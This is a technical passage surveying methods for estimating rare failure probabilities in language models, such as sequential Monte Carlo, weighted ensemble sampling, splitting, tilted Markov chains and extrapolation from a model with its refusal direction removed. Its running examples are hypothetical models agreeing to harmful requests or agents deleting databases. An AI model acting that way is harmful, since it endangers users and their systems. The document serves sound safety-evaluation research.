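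The ideal score is the prefix value V. In the example, an agreeing prefix has V = 0.1 and a refusing prefix has V = 0, so resampling would keep only agreeing particles. The evaluator can also use V to choose the tokens:

q(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁) = p(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁) × V(y₁…yₜ) / V(y₁…yₜ₋₁)

These probabilities add up to one because the value of a prefix is the average value of its possible extensions. The first token's weight is then μ, and every later weight is 1. This is the perfect proposal q*, written one token at a time, so the estimate has zero variance.

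With approximate scores, the variance can still grow linearly if the scores stay within a fixed factor of V and no single token is far more likely among failures than under the proposal. The influence of early tokens on later text no longer has to fade, but the scores must reflect which beginnings are more likely to lead to failure.

### How accurate do the scores have to be?

Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, analyse SMC when the base model extends the particles and approximate scores guide the resampling. Their guarantee concerns the distribution of the sampled outputs, not the estimate of μ, but it depends on the same two conditions. Let C be the largest factor by which one token can raise the prefix value, and let D be an upper limit on the chi-square divergence between the correct distribution of prefixes and the one that the scores imply. For outputs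 of H tokens, the total variation error (the largest difference in the probability of any event) is at most

√( H² · C · (1 + D) / N )

This bound is polynomial in output length, but loose. For a 500-token output with exact scores and an opening word that raises the chance of failure 1,000-fold, guaranteeing an error below 0.1 would take 25 billion particles.

Golowich and colleagues also prove lower bounds on the number of particles needed for an output of length H. Even with exact scores, ordinary SMC with base-model extensions can need a number of particles proportional to √H. If the scores are wrong by up to a constant factor, any method that chooses its particles without looking at later scores can need at least about log H / log log H particles. These requirements are mild, but they still grow with output length.

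A test of the theory on Qwen3-0.6B used the same model with a different prompt as the target, so the exact prefix values were known. With 32 particles and 64-token outputs, the error rose as the scores were made less accurate. SMC had a lower error on average than weighting complete outputs, with 2 to 128 particles. This is direct evidence that resampling helps on text, but the outputs were short and the target was not a rare failure.

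Research on mathematical reasoning covers much longer outputs, but it measures how often answers are correct. In *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling*, Giannone, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that a scoring model was overconfident about partial solutions of 1,000 tokens, so resampling on its scores discarded solutions that might have turned out to be correct. During the first half of each solution, they made the resampling probabilities more even whenever ESS fell to half of N or below. This raised the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 60% to 66% on 128 problems from the MATH500 benchmark.

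However, accuracy is a poor guide to how well a method estimates probabilities. On ten MATH500 problems, Golowich and colleagues found that scores with a larger chi-square error often gave higher accuracy. A method can solve a problem by finding one correct solution, but to estimate μ it has to cover all the main ways the model can fail. An evaluator can still flatten the resampling probabilities, but must then weight each copy to correct for the change.

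### Learning scores for a failure nobody has seen

Zhao and colleagues train the twist function by contrast. Let πₜ be the distribution of prefixes that the current scores imply, which is proportional to p times ψ. Training minimises

Σ KL(q*ₜ‖πₜ), for t = 1 to L

Each update raises the scores of prefixes taken from failing outputs and lowers the scores of prefixes that the current twist function favours. This direction of the KL divergence heavily penalises scores that are far too low for some of the base model's failures, which should make SMC less likely to discard promising prefixes early.

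One way to get failing outputs for training is to run the base model until it fails, which takes 1/μ outputs per example on average. Zhao and colleagues also use weighted outputs from SMC itself, but if none of these outputs fails, all their final weights are zero. Training a classifier on ordinary outputs to predict failure has the same problem, because nearly every label is "no failure". Yang and colleagues therefore treat finding the training examples as itself a rare-event problem.

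Resampling worked for Zhao and colleagues on a moderately rare failure. They asked a 33-million-parameter story model to continue "Once upon a time, there was a" and counted a story as a failure if a classifier was more than 99% sure that it was toxic. Finding one such story by running the base model can take hundreds of thousands of samples. Importance sampling with the base model as the proposal generally produced none. Resampling with learned scores eventually gave accurate estimates, and using the scores to choose tokens reduced the number of particles needed by orders of magnitude.

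Once the learned scores were built into the proposal, resampling neither helped nor hurt. The scores were useful mainly because they improved the proposal, so this experiment doesn't show that resampling prevents weight collapse on long outputs.

In a related test, Zhao and colleagues replaced the strict threshold with the classifier's probability of toxicity, which gives a useful signal even on mild stories. The divergence from the target to their learned proposal was 1.07 nats, a KL threshold of about three samples. On a harder task, writing 15 tokens that lead into a given 10-token continuation, the divergence averaged 8.87 nats, or about 7,000 samples. The difficulty of the target can therefore matter far more than the number of tokens.

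Later work has mostly improved how the scores are trained and reduced the computation they need. *Improving Constrained Language Generation via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) adds self-distillation for outputs that have to satisfy a constraint. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) describes a trade-off between using scores with limited capacity and running two models for every token. For discrete diffusion models, which refine a whole sequence over many steps, *Contrastive Distribution Matching for Amortized Sequential Monte Carlo in Discrete Diffusion* (2026) uses a small scoring head that takes the base model's internal state as input and adds less than 5% to the base model's running time.

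*Foresight* (2026) addresses the shortage of examples by starting simulations inside the rare event, letting them drift away, and reversing the recorded paths to show how a system reaches the event. The method needs reversible dynamics and a way to sample from the event. A language model writes only from left to right, so an evaluator can't easily work backwards from a harmful ending to the beginnings that would produce it.

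Scores can also be written by hand. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo and Small Language Models* (2026) suggests rewarding partial sentences that already contain words typical of the desired construction. For an agent, a score could reward gaining the permissions needed to delete a database. Such a score needs no examples of failure, but it won't reward routes to failure that its author didn't think of.

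### Bounds from both sides

Zhao and colleagues also propose a way to test the estimate, using two versions of the SMC calculation. The ordinary version gives μ̂. The other version, which we can write as μ̂⁺, includes one failing output drawn at random from the base model's failures and keeps at least one copy of it at every resampling. On average, their logarithms lie on either side of the truth:

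E[ln μ̂] ≤ ln μ ≤ E[ln μ̂⁺]

The quantity between the two bounds, ln μ, is the log normalising constant of q*, because dividing by μ makes the probabilities in q* add up to one. The gap between the bounds is an upper limit on the sum of the KL divergences, in both directions, between the distribution of sampled outputs and that of the base model's real failures. Both bounds approach ln μ as N grows.

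The test also works without resampling, so we can apply it to the earlier two-route example. An ordinary run of 1,000 draws usually gives an estimate of 10⁻⁶. Including a random base-model failure usually raises this to about 9 × 10⁻⁴, because most such failures come from route B. On average, the bounds are about 2.6 orders of magnitude apart, which reveals the missing route.

The second calculation also gives an upper limit on μ, which the proposal's own samples can't provide. The average of 1/μ̂⁺ is at most 1/μ, so by Markov's inequality μ̂⁺ is at least ten times too low in at most one run in ten. An evaluator can therefore say with 90% confidence that μ is below 10μ̂⁺. In the usual run with a route B failure, this limit is about 0.009, which is valid but very loose.

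However, the failure has to be a random draw from the base model's failures, so an example from red-teaming doesn't qualify. Searching for one with naive Monte Carlo already gives a rough estimate of μ, so the bounds are most useful for testing methods on moderately rare failures, where the evaluator can reuse the same examples for many proposals. A wide gap between the bounds shows that something is wrong but doesn't give the true value.

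### Lost ancestors

Resampling evens out the weights by copying particles, and copies share the same earlier tokens. After many resamplings, all the surviving outputs may descend from a single early prefix, even though ESS is high.

Resampling can quickly reduce the number of distinct ancestors. According to *Asymptotic genealogies of interacting particle systems* (2018), the expected number of steps back to a common ancestor grows only in proportion to the number of particles, N. In the two-token example with 1,000 particles, an approximation from population genetics suggests that resampling after every token would leave about four distinct ancestors at 500 tokens, and usually one or two at 2,000. Resampling only when the ESS falls below N/2 would leave about 70 at 500 tokens.

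Losing ancestors is harmless in that example because the early tokens don't influence later ones. *Towards Practical Bayesian Parameter and State Estimation* warns that the problem is worse in models with long memory, and early tokens in text often influence much later ones.

Suppose 100 particles have reached token 20 in the right proportions, with 10 on route A and 90 on route B, but the twist function underrates route B prefixes by a factor of 1,000. Resampling on these scores removes every route B particle in 41% of runs. In those runs, the final estimate is about a tenth of μ, yet its in-event ESS can still be 100.

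In another 37% of runs, exactly one route B particle survives. When later scores correct the mistake, the particle's weight rises 1,000-fold, and the next resampling turns about 91 of the 100 particles into copies of it. At that point the estimate is within about 10% of μ and ESS returns to 100, but nearly everything the evaluator learns about route B from then on depends on one 20-token opening.

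A simple diagnostic is to count the ancestors. The evaluator gives each particle a label early in the output, for example at token 20, and copies the label whenever the particle is copied. This takes no extra model runs. At the end, let W_a be the total weight of the failing outputs with label a, and calculate

ancestor ESS = (Σ W_a)² / Σ W_a²

If 400 failures have equal weights but 380 descend from one ancestor, 15 from another and 5 from a third, the in-event ESS is 400 but the ancestor ESS is about 1.1.

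Researchers also use these labels to estimate the variance of particle filters from a single run. *Numerically stable online estimation of variance in particle filters* (2017) reports that one such estimator returns zero once all the particles share an ancestor, however large the true variance is. The paper's remedy is to trace ancestry back only a limited number of steps. That suits systems whose early states have little effect on later ones, but with text it could leave out the effect of an opening that decided the outcome.

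An estimate can be good even when the ancestor count is low. If nearly all the base model's failures begin with the same few words, particles can share those words without making the estimate worse. A high count doesn't guarantee good coverage, because different ancestors may lead to the same kind of failure. Still, an evaluator who finds only a few ancestors should treat the result as if it came from a handful of samples. Splitting the compute among several independent SMC runs and averaging their estimates guarantees some unrelated ancestors, but leaves each run with fewer particles.

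### A trial on rare tokens

Yang and colleagues tried a version of twisted SMC on ten single-token failures with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁶. They scored each prefix for resampling by sampling 20 two-token continuations and averaging the log probability that the model gave to the target token. The method was on average 0.87 times as efficient as naive Monte Carlo. Repeated resampling concentrated the particles on a few high-scoring prefixes.

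The result is good evidence against this particular score. Looking two tokens ahead gives little information about a token that could appear much later, and an average log probability isn't an estimate of the prefix value. The paper doesn't describe changing the proposal for this trial, so the base model presumably extended the particles.

If so, even exact prefix values might not have helped. Suppose the target token has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ after every prefix. All prefixes of the same length that don't yet contain the token are then equally likely to lead to it, so resampling can't improve the odds by favoring some over others, and the base model still has to produce the token by chance. Resampling can help only when some prefixes make the token much more likely than others.

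Learned twist functions can avoid this problem by changing the proposal. A twist function that gives a high score to any prefix ending in the target token would make the proposal sample that token far more often. The trial didn't test learned twist functions, so it doesn't show how Zhao and colleagues' method would perform on the same events.

Weighted failures from the retrained proposals of Yang and colleagues could serve as the missing training examples for a twist function. Testing the learned proposal on longer outputs, with and without resampling, would show whether resampling keeps the estimates accurate at greater lengths.

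## Can splitting, Markov chains or extrapolation avoid long products of token ratios?

If the base model writes every token, every token ratio equals one and there is no long product to collapse. The evaluator then needs another way to reach rare failures, such as copying promising partial outputs, editing complete ones, or measuring failures in a less safe model and extrapolating. Each method can still miss the main way a model fails.

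### Copying promising beginnings

Biophysicists introduced weighted ensemble sampling in the 1990s to simulate proteins binding to each other. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to text. The method starts with N empty particles, each with weight 1/N, and repeats four steps.

1. The base model extends every particle by a fixed number of tokens. The weights stay the same.
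2. The evaluator sorts the particles into groups that should differ in how likely they are to end in failure.
3. Each group b gets a new number of particles, n_b. Liu and colleagues divide the N particles about equally between the occupied groups.
4. Within each group, the evaluator draws n_b particles with replacement, choosing each with probability proportional to its weight. If the group's total weight was W_b, each copy gets weight W_b/n_b.

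When the outputs are complete, the estimate μ̂ is the total weight of those that fail.

For example, suppose one particle in 1,000 has agreed to a harmful request and the other 999 have refused. With two groups, the agreeing particle becomes 500 copies, each with weight 0.001/500 = 2 × 10⁻⁶. The refusing particles are reduced to 500, each with a weight of about 0.002. Half the remaining computation goes to a beginning that has 0.1% of the probability.

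A weight here is the share of the base model's probability that a particle represents. The weights always add up to one, and they change only when the evaluator copies or drops particles. With m equally sized groups, no particle's weight can exceed m/N, however long the output is.

### Why the estimate is unbiased

The sum of every particle's weight times its prefix value is μ at the start, when all particles are empty. At the end, each prefix value is 1 or 0, so the sum is the estimate. Liu and colleagues prove that neither extending nor copying particles changes the sum on average.

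Extending the prefixes leaves the expected weighted sum of their values unchanged because the value of a prefix is the average value of its possible extensions. Copying also leaves it unchanged. A particle drawn from group b has an expected prefix value equal to the group's weighted average. The group's n_b copies each have weight W_b/n_b, so their expected total contribution is W_b times that average, which is what the group contributed before.

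The argument works for any N, any rule for forming groups and any division of particles between them, provided the choices use only the text written so far. The groups can even change from one checkpoint to the next. Bad groups only increase the variance, which has two parts:

Var(μ̂) = Σ E[ Σ wᵢ² Uᵢ ] + Σ E[ Σ W_b² G_b / n_b ]

The first part covers the writing stages. Uᵢ is the variance of particle i's prefix value after its next extension, so this part is large when the next extension could greatly change a heavily weighted particle's chance of failing. The second part covers the copying. G_b is the weighted variance of prefix values within group b. If all the particles in a group are equally likely to fail, it doesn't matter which ones the evaluator copies, and G_b is zero.

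A grouping therefore only has to put prefixes with similar values together, without estimating those values. A twist function does have to estimate them, and being wrong by a factor of 1,000 can make the final estimate much worse.

### When no particle has the rare beginning

The variance formula implies that the method suits failures that require several steps, each much more likely than the failure itself. Suppose an agent can delete a database only by taking four steps in a row, and the base model takes each one 10% of the time, so μ = 10⁻⁴. If the evaluator regroups after every step and gives half the particles to the group that has taken every step so far, the relative variance is about 63/N. Reaching a relative standard error of 10% then takes about 6,300 particles, compared with a million outputs for naive Monte Carlo.

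For the earlier model that agrees to a harmful request once in 1,000 replies, μ is again 10⁻⁴, but most of the rarity comes from the opening. Regrouping after the opening gives a relative variance of about 1,020/N, so 10% precision takes around 100,000 particles. The steered model that always wrote an agreeing opening needed only 900 draws for the same precision.

The difference arises because the evaluator can copy an agreeing particle only after the base model has produced one. With 1,000 particles, 37% of runs never contain one, so their estimate is zero. Adding checkpoints after the opening doesn't help those runs.

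Grouping can also make the estimate worse by leaving fewer particles to explore ordinary-looking text. With 12 groups and 14,336 particles, a group holding nearly all the probability gets only about 1,200 particles, each with a weight of about 8 × 10⁻⁴. If one of them unexpectedly fails when μ is 10⁻⁵, the estimate is about 80 times too high. If none of them fails, the estimate misses every failure that starts out looking harmless. In both cases the weights of all particles are well behaved, even though the particles under-cover the failures.

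Liu and colleagues derive a related result about the number of groups. If the evaluator splits one group into two with the same prospects, one holding 99% of the probability and the other 1%, and assigns half the particles to each, that checkpoint's contribution to the variance nearly doubles.

### Tests on stories and harmful requests

Liu and colleagues compare several ways of forming groups. The simplest applies the failure score to the unfinished text, but a toxicity score gives little information about a story's first four words. Their hybrid method clusters the model's internal activations early on and switches to the failure score later. The version they found most reliable averages the final layer's activations over the tokens written so far, compresses the result to 32 numbers and forms 12 clusters.

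The first task adapts Zhao and colleagues' toxic-story test. TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on children's stories, generates 20-token continuations, and the evaluator regroups 14,336 particles every four tokens. The reference probability is 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ for one prompt, about a girl trying to open a huge cabinet.

| Grouping | Mean estimate | Standard deviation between runs | Runs with an estimate of zero | Gain over naive Monte Carlo |
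|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final-layer activations, then score | 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.00 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9% | 2.16 times |
| Score only | 1.86 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.79 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.9% | 0.38 times |
| Random | 2.14 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.00 × 10⁻⁵ | 91.2% | 0.18 times |

The gain is the number of outputs that naive Monte Carlo would need for the same variance, divided by the number of particles. Naive Monte Carlo with 14,336 outputs would return zero about 84% of the time, so the hybrid method finds failures far more reliably. But the standard deviation of its estimates is still more than 150% of their mean, so the gain is only about two. Most runs presumably give low estimates and a few give very high ones.

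The paper emphasises how close the mean estimates are to the reference, with an error of 4.2% for the best grouping in the table and 1.0% for another. This agreement is partly luck, because the reference comes from about 13 failures in 1,048,576 outputs and so has a relative standard error of about 28%, and the mean of 40 runs is uncertain by about 25%.

The paper also lists an ESS of 4,085 for random grouping and defines it as ESS over failing outputs. An ESS defined that way can't exceed the number of failures, and only about 14 of the 14,336 particles failed in an average run, so the figures in this column probably cover all particles. The hybrid method's listed ESS is 752. Even if that figure did cover only the failures, it would suggest a relative standard error of about 4%, but the runs differed by far more because particles copied from the same few beginnings are not independent evidence.

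The second task is closer to a real safety evaluation. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B write 256-token answers to harmful requests, with 1,024 particles and a regrouping every 16 tokens. For three of the Llama requests, the reference probabilities are 2.6%, 3.8% and 0.25%. The hybrid method's mean estimates have relative errors of 14%, 16% and 26%, compared with 31%, 44% and 129% for the steering method of Angell and colleagues. Twisted SMC does worse on the first two requests.

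That comparison puts the rival methods at a disadvantage. Each was also limited to 1,024 outputs but used 768 of them for training, which left 256 for the estimate. On the first request, the steered proposal failed in only 2.3% of its outputs, slightly less often than the base model, so 768 outputs were apparently too few to train a useful proposal.

Naive Monte Carlo is a more informative comparison at these probabilities. With 1,024 outputs, its relative standard error would be about 19% on the first request and 16% on the second, while the hybrid method's estimates varied by about 20% of the reference on both. On the rarest request, the hybrid method's estimates varied by 27%, against about 62% for naive Monte Carlo, although a standard deviation from five runs is very rough. Weighted ensemble sampling therefore stays stable at 256 tokens, but these failures are common enough that naive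 Monte Carlo does about as well on two of the three requests. The tests on failures with probabilities near 10⁻⁵ only go up to 20 tokens.

### When the definition of failure changes

Because the base model wrote all the text, an evaluator can apply a new definition of failure to the stored outputs and get another unbiased estimate. This is useful when somebody improves a judge or recognises a new kind of harm.

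Liu and colleagues tested this by lowering the toxicity threshold after the runs had finished, which raised the reference probability for one prompt from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. Estimates from three hybrid groupings were within about 2% of the new reference. Estimates from the steered proposal and twisted SMC, both built for the original threshold, were around 60% too low.

They also prove a lower bound on the relative variance when an evaluator reuses a proposal's outputs. If newly included failures make up a share ρ of the total failure probability, and the old proposal produces them with probability η, the relative variance is at least

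(ρ²/η − 1) / N

In this test ρ was about 0.85. If η were 10⁻⁴, the bound would be about 7,200/N, worse than naive Monte Carlo's 3,500/N at that probability. A proposal becomes less useful for a broader definition as it gets closer to the perfect proposal for the old one.

### Rising score levels

Adaptive multilevel splitting, which reaches a rare event through a series of easier ones, needs a score s that reaches some value τ exactly when the failure happens. With levels L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K = τ,

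μ = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ τ | s ≥ L_{K−1})

The evaluator scores a population of samples, sets the next level so that a fixed fraction scores above it, and discards the rest. Copies of the survivors replace the discarded samples, and a Markov chain moves the copies without letting any fall below the level. Multiplying the surviving fractions gives the estimated failure probability. If 40% survive each time, reaching a probability of 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 levels.

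The product has one factor per level, and each factor is a fraction that the evaluator measures directly. In an ideal version with independent samples at every level, 2,000 samples would give a relative standard error of about 13% for a failure probability of 10⁻⁹.

The splitting method mentioned earlier, Parulekar and Liu's GA-AMLS, uses this scheme. Its samples are vectors of internal activations from just before the model computes its next-token logits (the raw numbers that it converts into probabilities). The score s is the target token's logit minus the highest logit of any other token, so the target token has the top logit when s reaches zero. At each level, each of 2,000 vectors makes 900 small random moves, guided by a distribution that Parulekar and Liu fitted to 65,536 real activation vectors.

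They tested the method on transformers with one, two and four layers, using target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They set their loss to penalise overestimates and underestimates equally, and averaged it over eight prompt distributions. On the one-layer model, the average loss was 17 for splitting and 67 for QLD. The two were nearly equal on the two-layer model, and were 28 and 47 on the four-layer model. Wu and Hilton's two importance sampling methods had losses between 225 and 707, and often returned zero because they found no prompt that produced the target token.

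Splitting took 300 to 400 times as long as QLD for each token. Its errors also far exceeded the ideal 13%, sometimes reaching several orders of magnitude. The Markov chains seemed to work properly, even in runs whose estimates were far too low. They accepted about the intended share of moves, and the scores became nearly uncorrelated with their earlier values within roughly 9 to 13 moves. Parulekar and Liu trace the deepest underestimates to the fitted distribution, which doesn't match the tails of the real activations.

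In these experiments the prompt is random and the model produces one token, so they don't test long outputs. Parulekar and Liu leave failures that develop over several tokens to future work. Splitting could also work on text directly if there were a way to vary a complete output and still get text the base model would plausibly produce.

### Editing complete outputs

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) use an edit that does this in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*. It comes from transition path sampling, a method chemists use to study rare molecular events. The evaluator picks a random position in an existing output, deletes everything after it, and has the base model write a new ending.

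The aim is to sample from a tilted version of the base model that favours outputs with a high score φ:

p_λ(y) = p(y) · exp(λ·φ(y)) / Z(λ)

Here λ sets the strength of the tilt, and Z(λ) is the unknown constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. For outputs of fixed length, the evaluator accepts an edit with probability

min( 1, exp( λ·(φ(new) − φ(old)) ) )

The chain always accepts an edit that raises the score. With λ = 2, it accepts 5% of edits that lower the score by 1.5. When it rejects an edit, it repeats the old output as the next sample.

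The standard acceptance rule for Markov chains compares how probable the two outputs are under the target and how likely the proposed edit is in each direction. The old and new outputs share their opening, so its probability cancels. The base model's probability for each ending appears in both the target and the edit probability, so it cancels too. Only the scores remain, and the evaluator needs no token probabilities. The method therefore works through an interface that returns only text, provided the evaluator can have the model continue a given opening.

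Length still matters because it affects how often edits succeed. A new ending is typical base-model text, so under a strong tilt it will usually score lower than the unusual text it replaces. An edit near the start is likely to fail because it replaces almost everything, while an edit near the end may succeed but changes only a few tokens. The chain can therefore keep the same opening for a very long time. Like the loss of ancestors in sequential Monte Carlo, this would hide other routes to the same failure.

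### Joining the tilted distributions

To get back to the base model's probabilities, Dorman and colleagues run chains at several strengths of tilt and treat all the samples as draws from one mixture. If a share α_k of the samples comes from tilt λ_k, the weight of an output is

w(y) = 1 / Σ α_k · exp(λ_k·φ(y)) / Z(λ_k), with the sum running over the tilts

The base model's probability p(y) cancels again, so the weight depends only on the output's score. Two 2,000-token outputs with the same score have the same weight, even if their words differ.

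The evaluator can estimate each unknown constant Z(λ_k) as an average over the weighted samples. The weights depend on the constants, so the evaluator estimates both by solving for them together. Chemists call this method the multistate Bennett acceptance ratio (MBAR).

This works only if the distributions overlap. Suppose scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 under the base model, and a failure is a score at least 6 above the average, so μ is about 10⁻⁹. A tilt of λ then raises the average score by λ. Chains at λ = 0, 1, 2, …, 6 overlap with their neighbours, so each neighbouring pair can be used to estimate the ratio of their constants. An output that just reaches the threshold gets a weight of about 6 × 10⁻⁸. With chains only at λ = 0 and λ = 6, almost no score would be typical of both, so the estimated ratio would be unreliable.

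### Results on 100-token stories

Dorman and colleagues tested the method on TinyStories-8M, using 100-token continuations of one prompt and two scores. The first score was a readability index based on word and sentence length, and a high value is a kind of failure for a model that should write for small children. The second was the log probability of the continuation.

They used ten strengths of tilt in each direction and increased the tilt gradually so that each stage started from a suitable output. Each edit regenerated 50 tokens on average. Editing produced about 8 million outputs for roughly the same number of tokens as writing 4.2 million from scratch.

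Direct sampling found few or no examples of extreme scores. The tilted chains covered the whole range and could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling could, with much narrower confidence intervals in the tails. Many of the least readable outputs they found repeated a syllable dozens of times and had a high probability under the model. Evaluators would be unlikely to look for such text, and a proposal built around long words might have missed it.

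The most extreme scores have no independent reference. Dorman and colleagues compared estimates from the first half of each chain with estimates from the whole chain, and some tail estimates changed by nearly as much as their own value. They conclude that the tail estimates are probably right to within an order of magnitude. That seems reasonable if the chains found all the main types of output, but this comparison can't show whether they did.

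### When the chains find no failures

Almost every edit changes a readability index a little, so a chain can raise the index gradually. But if φ equals 1 for failures and 0 for everything else, edits between harmless outputs don't change the score. The chain accepts them all and reaches a failure only when the base model produces one by chance. Dorman and colleagues acknowledge that such cases need a smoother substitute score closely related to the failure.

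Yang and colleagues compared this approach with their own method, Iterative Unalignment. The tilted chains gave accurate estimates for failure probabilities near 6 × 10⁻⁴. For probabilities below about 10⁻⁵, the chains found no failures but still passed the convergence checks. Yang and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, and a specialist in these chains might have chosen a better score or run them for longer.

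False reassurance is a more general problem with Markov chains. A common check, the Gelman–Rubin statistic, compares the variation between chains with the variation within them. Dorman and colleagues discard samples when it reaches 1.1. But chains that have never reached a failure can still pass this check if their samples of harmless text are similar enough.

### Extrapolating from a less safe model

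The last approach doesn't try to sample the base model's rare failures. Logit Path Extrapolation is the method that did better than importance sampling in the Qwen 3 4B comparison mentioned earlier. It mixes the base model's logits with those of a copy whose refusal direction has been removed:

mixed logits = α · (base model's logits) + (1 − α) · (altered model's logits)

At α = 0 the mixture is the altered model, which often complies with harmful requests, and at α = 1 it is the base model. The developers found that the logarithm of the failure rate falls roughly linearly as α increases, once the rate is below about 50%. They measure the rate at several values of α where failures are still common, fit a line to the logarithms and extend it to α = 1. For example, rates of 10% at α = 0.6 and 1% at α = 0.8 would give an estimate of 0.1% for the base model.

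A first pass with 10 outputs at each value of α finds where the rate reaches 50%. The second pass uses between 13 and 100 outputs at each value and stops when none of them fails. The method uses no importance weights, so the calculation is the same for an answer of 20 tokens as for one of 2,000.

The developers tested extrapolation on harmful requests with which Qwen 3 4B never complied in 100 attempts. They measured how well each method separated requests that produced at least one failure in 100,000 attempts from those that produced none. Extrapolation did as well as naive Monte Carlo while using up to 30 times fewer outputs.

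This tests ranking, which would be the same if every estimate were 1,000 times too low, so it doesn't establish how accurate the probabilities are. Small errors in the slope also matter more for rarer failures. With 100 outputs at each α, the lowest measurable rate is about 1%, so reaching 10⁻⁶ means extending the line by four orders of magnitude. A 10% error in the slope would then change the estimate by a factor of about three.

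A more serious objection is that some failures may stay rare along the whole path. In the earlier two-route example, the altered model deletes the database by a direct command half the time, but it deletes it through the faulty script about as rarely as the base model does. If the rate of direct commands follows a straight line on the log scale, it falls to 1% at about α = 0.3. An evaluator who fits the line to data up to that point sees only direct commands and extrapolates to a base-model failure rate of 10⁻⁶, which is ten times too low.

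The faulty script would visibly bend the curve only beyond α = 0.8, where both routes have a probability of about 10⁻⁵ and finding either takes around 50,000 outputs. The straight line would fit all the practical measurements well. Importance sampling from the altered model could also miss the faulty script, but it would converge to the right answer with enough outputs. More outputs at the same values of α would make the extrapolation more precise without correcting its error.

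### What each method needs

Tilted chains require the least access to the model, because they use only its text. Weighted ensemble sampling can also use only text if the evaluator groups partial outputs by their failure score, but the activation-based groups that performed best require access to the model's internals. Extrapolation requires an altered model that fails in the same ways as the original, and the logits of both models at every token.

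| Method | What guides it | Where the author tested it | How it can miss failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted ensemble | Groups of partial outputs with similar prospects | 20 tokens near 10⁻⁵, and 256 tokens for failures of about 0.25% or more | No particle has the rare beginning |
| GA-AMLS splitting | A rising score and a fitted distribution of activations | One token on random prompts, from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵ | The fitted distribution is wrong in its tails |
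| Score-tilted chains | A score on complete outputs that changes gradually | 100 tokens, without an independent reference for the rarest scores | The chains stay on one route or never reach a failure |
| Extrapolation | A steady trend between two models | Answers to harmful requests, ranked by whether 100,000 attempts produced a failure | A route stays rare along the whole path |

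## What happens on reasoning traces and agent runs of thousands of tokens?

A model working on a hard question or a software task may generate thousands of tokens before it produces anything a judge can assess. If the proposal generates all 5,000 tokens of a run and the in-event mismatch is 0.01 nats per token, the total mismatch is 50 nats. If half of the runs fail, the KL threshold is then about 10²² samples. An evaluator has to keep most of the token ratios out of the weight, but several obvious ways to do this change what the estimate measures.

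### Reasoning that the judge never reads

A reasoning model writes a chain of reasoning r and then an answer a. Angell and colleagues propose an estimator for this case, though limited compute kept them from testing it:

μ̂ = (1/N) Σ [ p(rᵢ, aᵢ) / q(rᵢ, aᵢ) ] · Φ(aᵢ)

The importance weight covers the reasoning as well as the answer, even though the judge reads only the answer. With 4,900 tokens of reasoning and a 100-token answer, the weight is a product of 5,000 factors, one per token. The evaluator needs both models' probabilities for every token, but an interface that hides the reasoning doesn't supply them for the reasoning tokens.

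Using only the answer's ratio given the reasoning, p(a | r)/q(a | r), can greatly overestimate the failure rate because it leaves out the ratio for the reasoning itself. Suppose a steered model reasons its way to helping with a harmful request half the time, and the base model does so once in a million attempts. Given reasoning that leads to helping, both models write much the same answer, so the answer's ratio is close to 1. The estimate is then about 0.5, when the true value is 10⁻⁶.

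The right weight for an answer on its own is p(a)/q(a), where each probability adds up every chain of reasoning that could have led to that answer. It equals the average of the full weights over the proposal's chains:

p(a)/q(a) = E_q[ w(r, a) | a ]

This ratio varies less than the full weight because it averages out differences in reasoning that don't affect the verdict. But computing it exactly means summing over every possible chain of reasoning, which is infeasible, and averaging over a few sampled chains makes the weights uneven again.

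### Tool results cancel out

In a run with several turns, the model's outputs alternate with messages from a user or results from a tool. The probability of the whole run is the product of the model's probabilities for its own outputs and the environment's probabilities for its replies. If the environment responds to a given history in the same way whichever model is running, its factors cancel:

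w = Π p(xₜ | history) / q(xₜ | history), with one factor for each of the model's turns

Angell and colleagues suggest this formula for conversations with a simulated user, but again do not test it. The evaluator does not need to know the probability of a web page or an error message. If an agent writes 40 turns of 125 tokens each and reads 200,000 tokens of tool output, its weight has 5,000 factors.

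The cancellation fails if the environment differs between the two models, as it would if the steered model also played the user. Text that the agent writes for itself, such as a summary of its earlier work, counts towards the weight when the agent generates it, even though it later returns as input. The output of any sub-agent that runs on the altered model also counts.

### The curse of horizon

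Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains systems through rewards, encountered this problem in off-policy evaluation, where they use data from one policy (a rule for choosing actions) to predict how well another would perform. Liu, Tang and colleagues note in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) that importance sampling has excessively high variance when runs are long, and that the variance may be unbounded when runs never end.

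Per-decision ratios are one partial remedy. They weight a reward at step t by the product of the ratios up to step t, because later actions can't have affected it. For failures, let Fₜ equal 1 if the failure first happens at token t and 0 otherwise, and let wₜ be the product of the first t ratios. The estimator averages Σ wₜFₜ over the sampled outputs. Stopping the weight when a forbidden command appears is a special case. This method never increases the variance of a failure estimate compared with weighting the whole output, but the weight for a failure at token 4,000 is still a product of 4,000 ratios.

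Liu, Tang and colleagues instead use marginal ratios, which compare how often the two policies visit each state. For a robot in a maze, a state could be the square it occupies. The weight for an action a in state s then has only two factors:

[ d_p(s) / d_q(s) ] × [ p(a | s) / q(a | s) ]

Here d_p(s) and d_q(s) are the long-run shares of time that the two policies spend in state s. The formula doesn't include the length of the route because many routes lead to the same square, and what happens next depends only on the square. The method learns the first factor from runs of the policy that produced the data.

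A language model's next token can depend on everything in its context, so the state is the entire history, and two different histories never merge into the same state. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) shows that the ratio between two models' distributions over prefixes is still the full product of token ratios.

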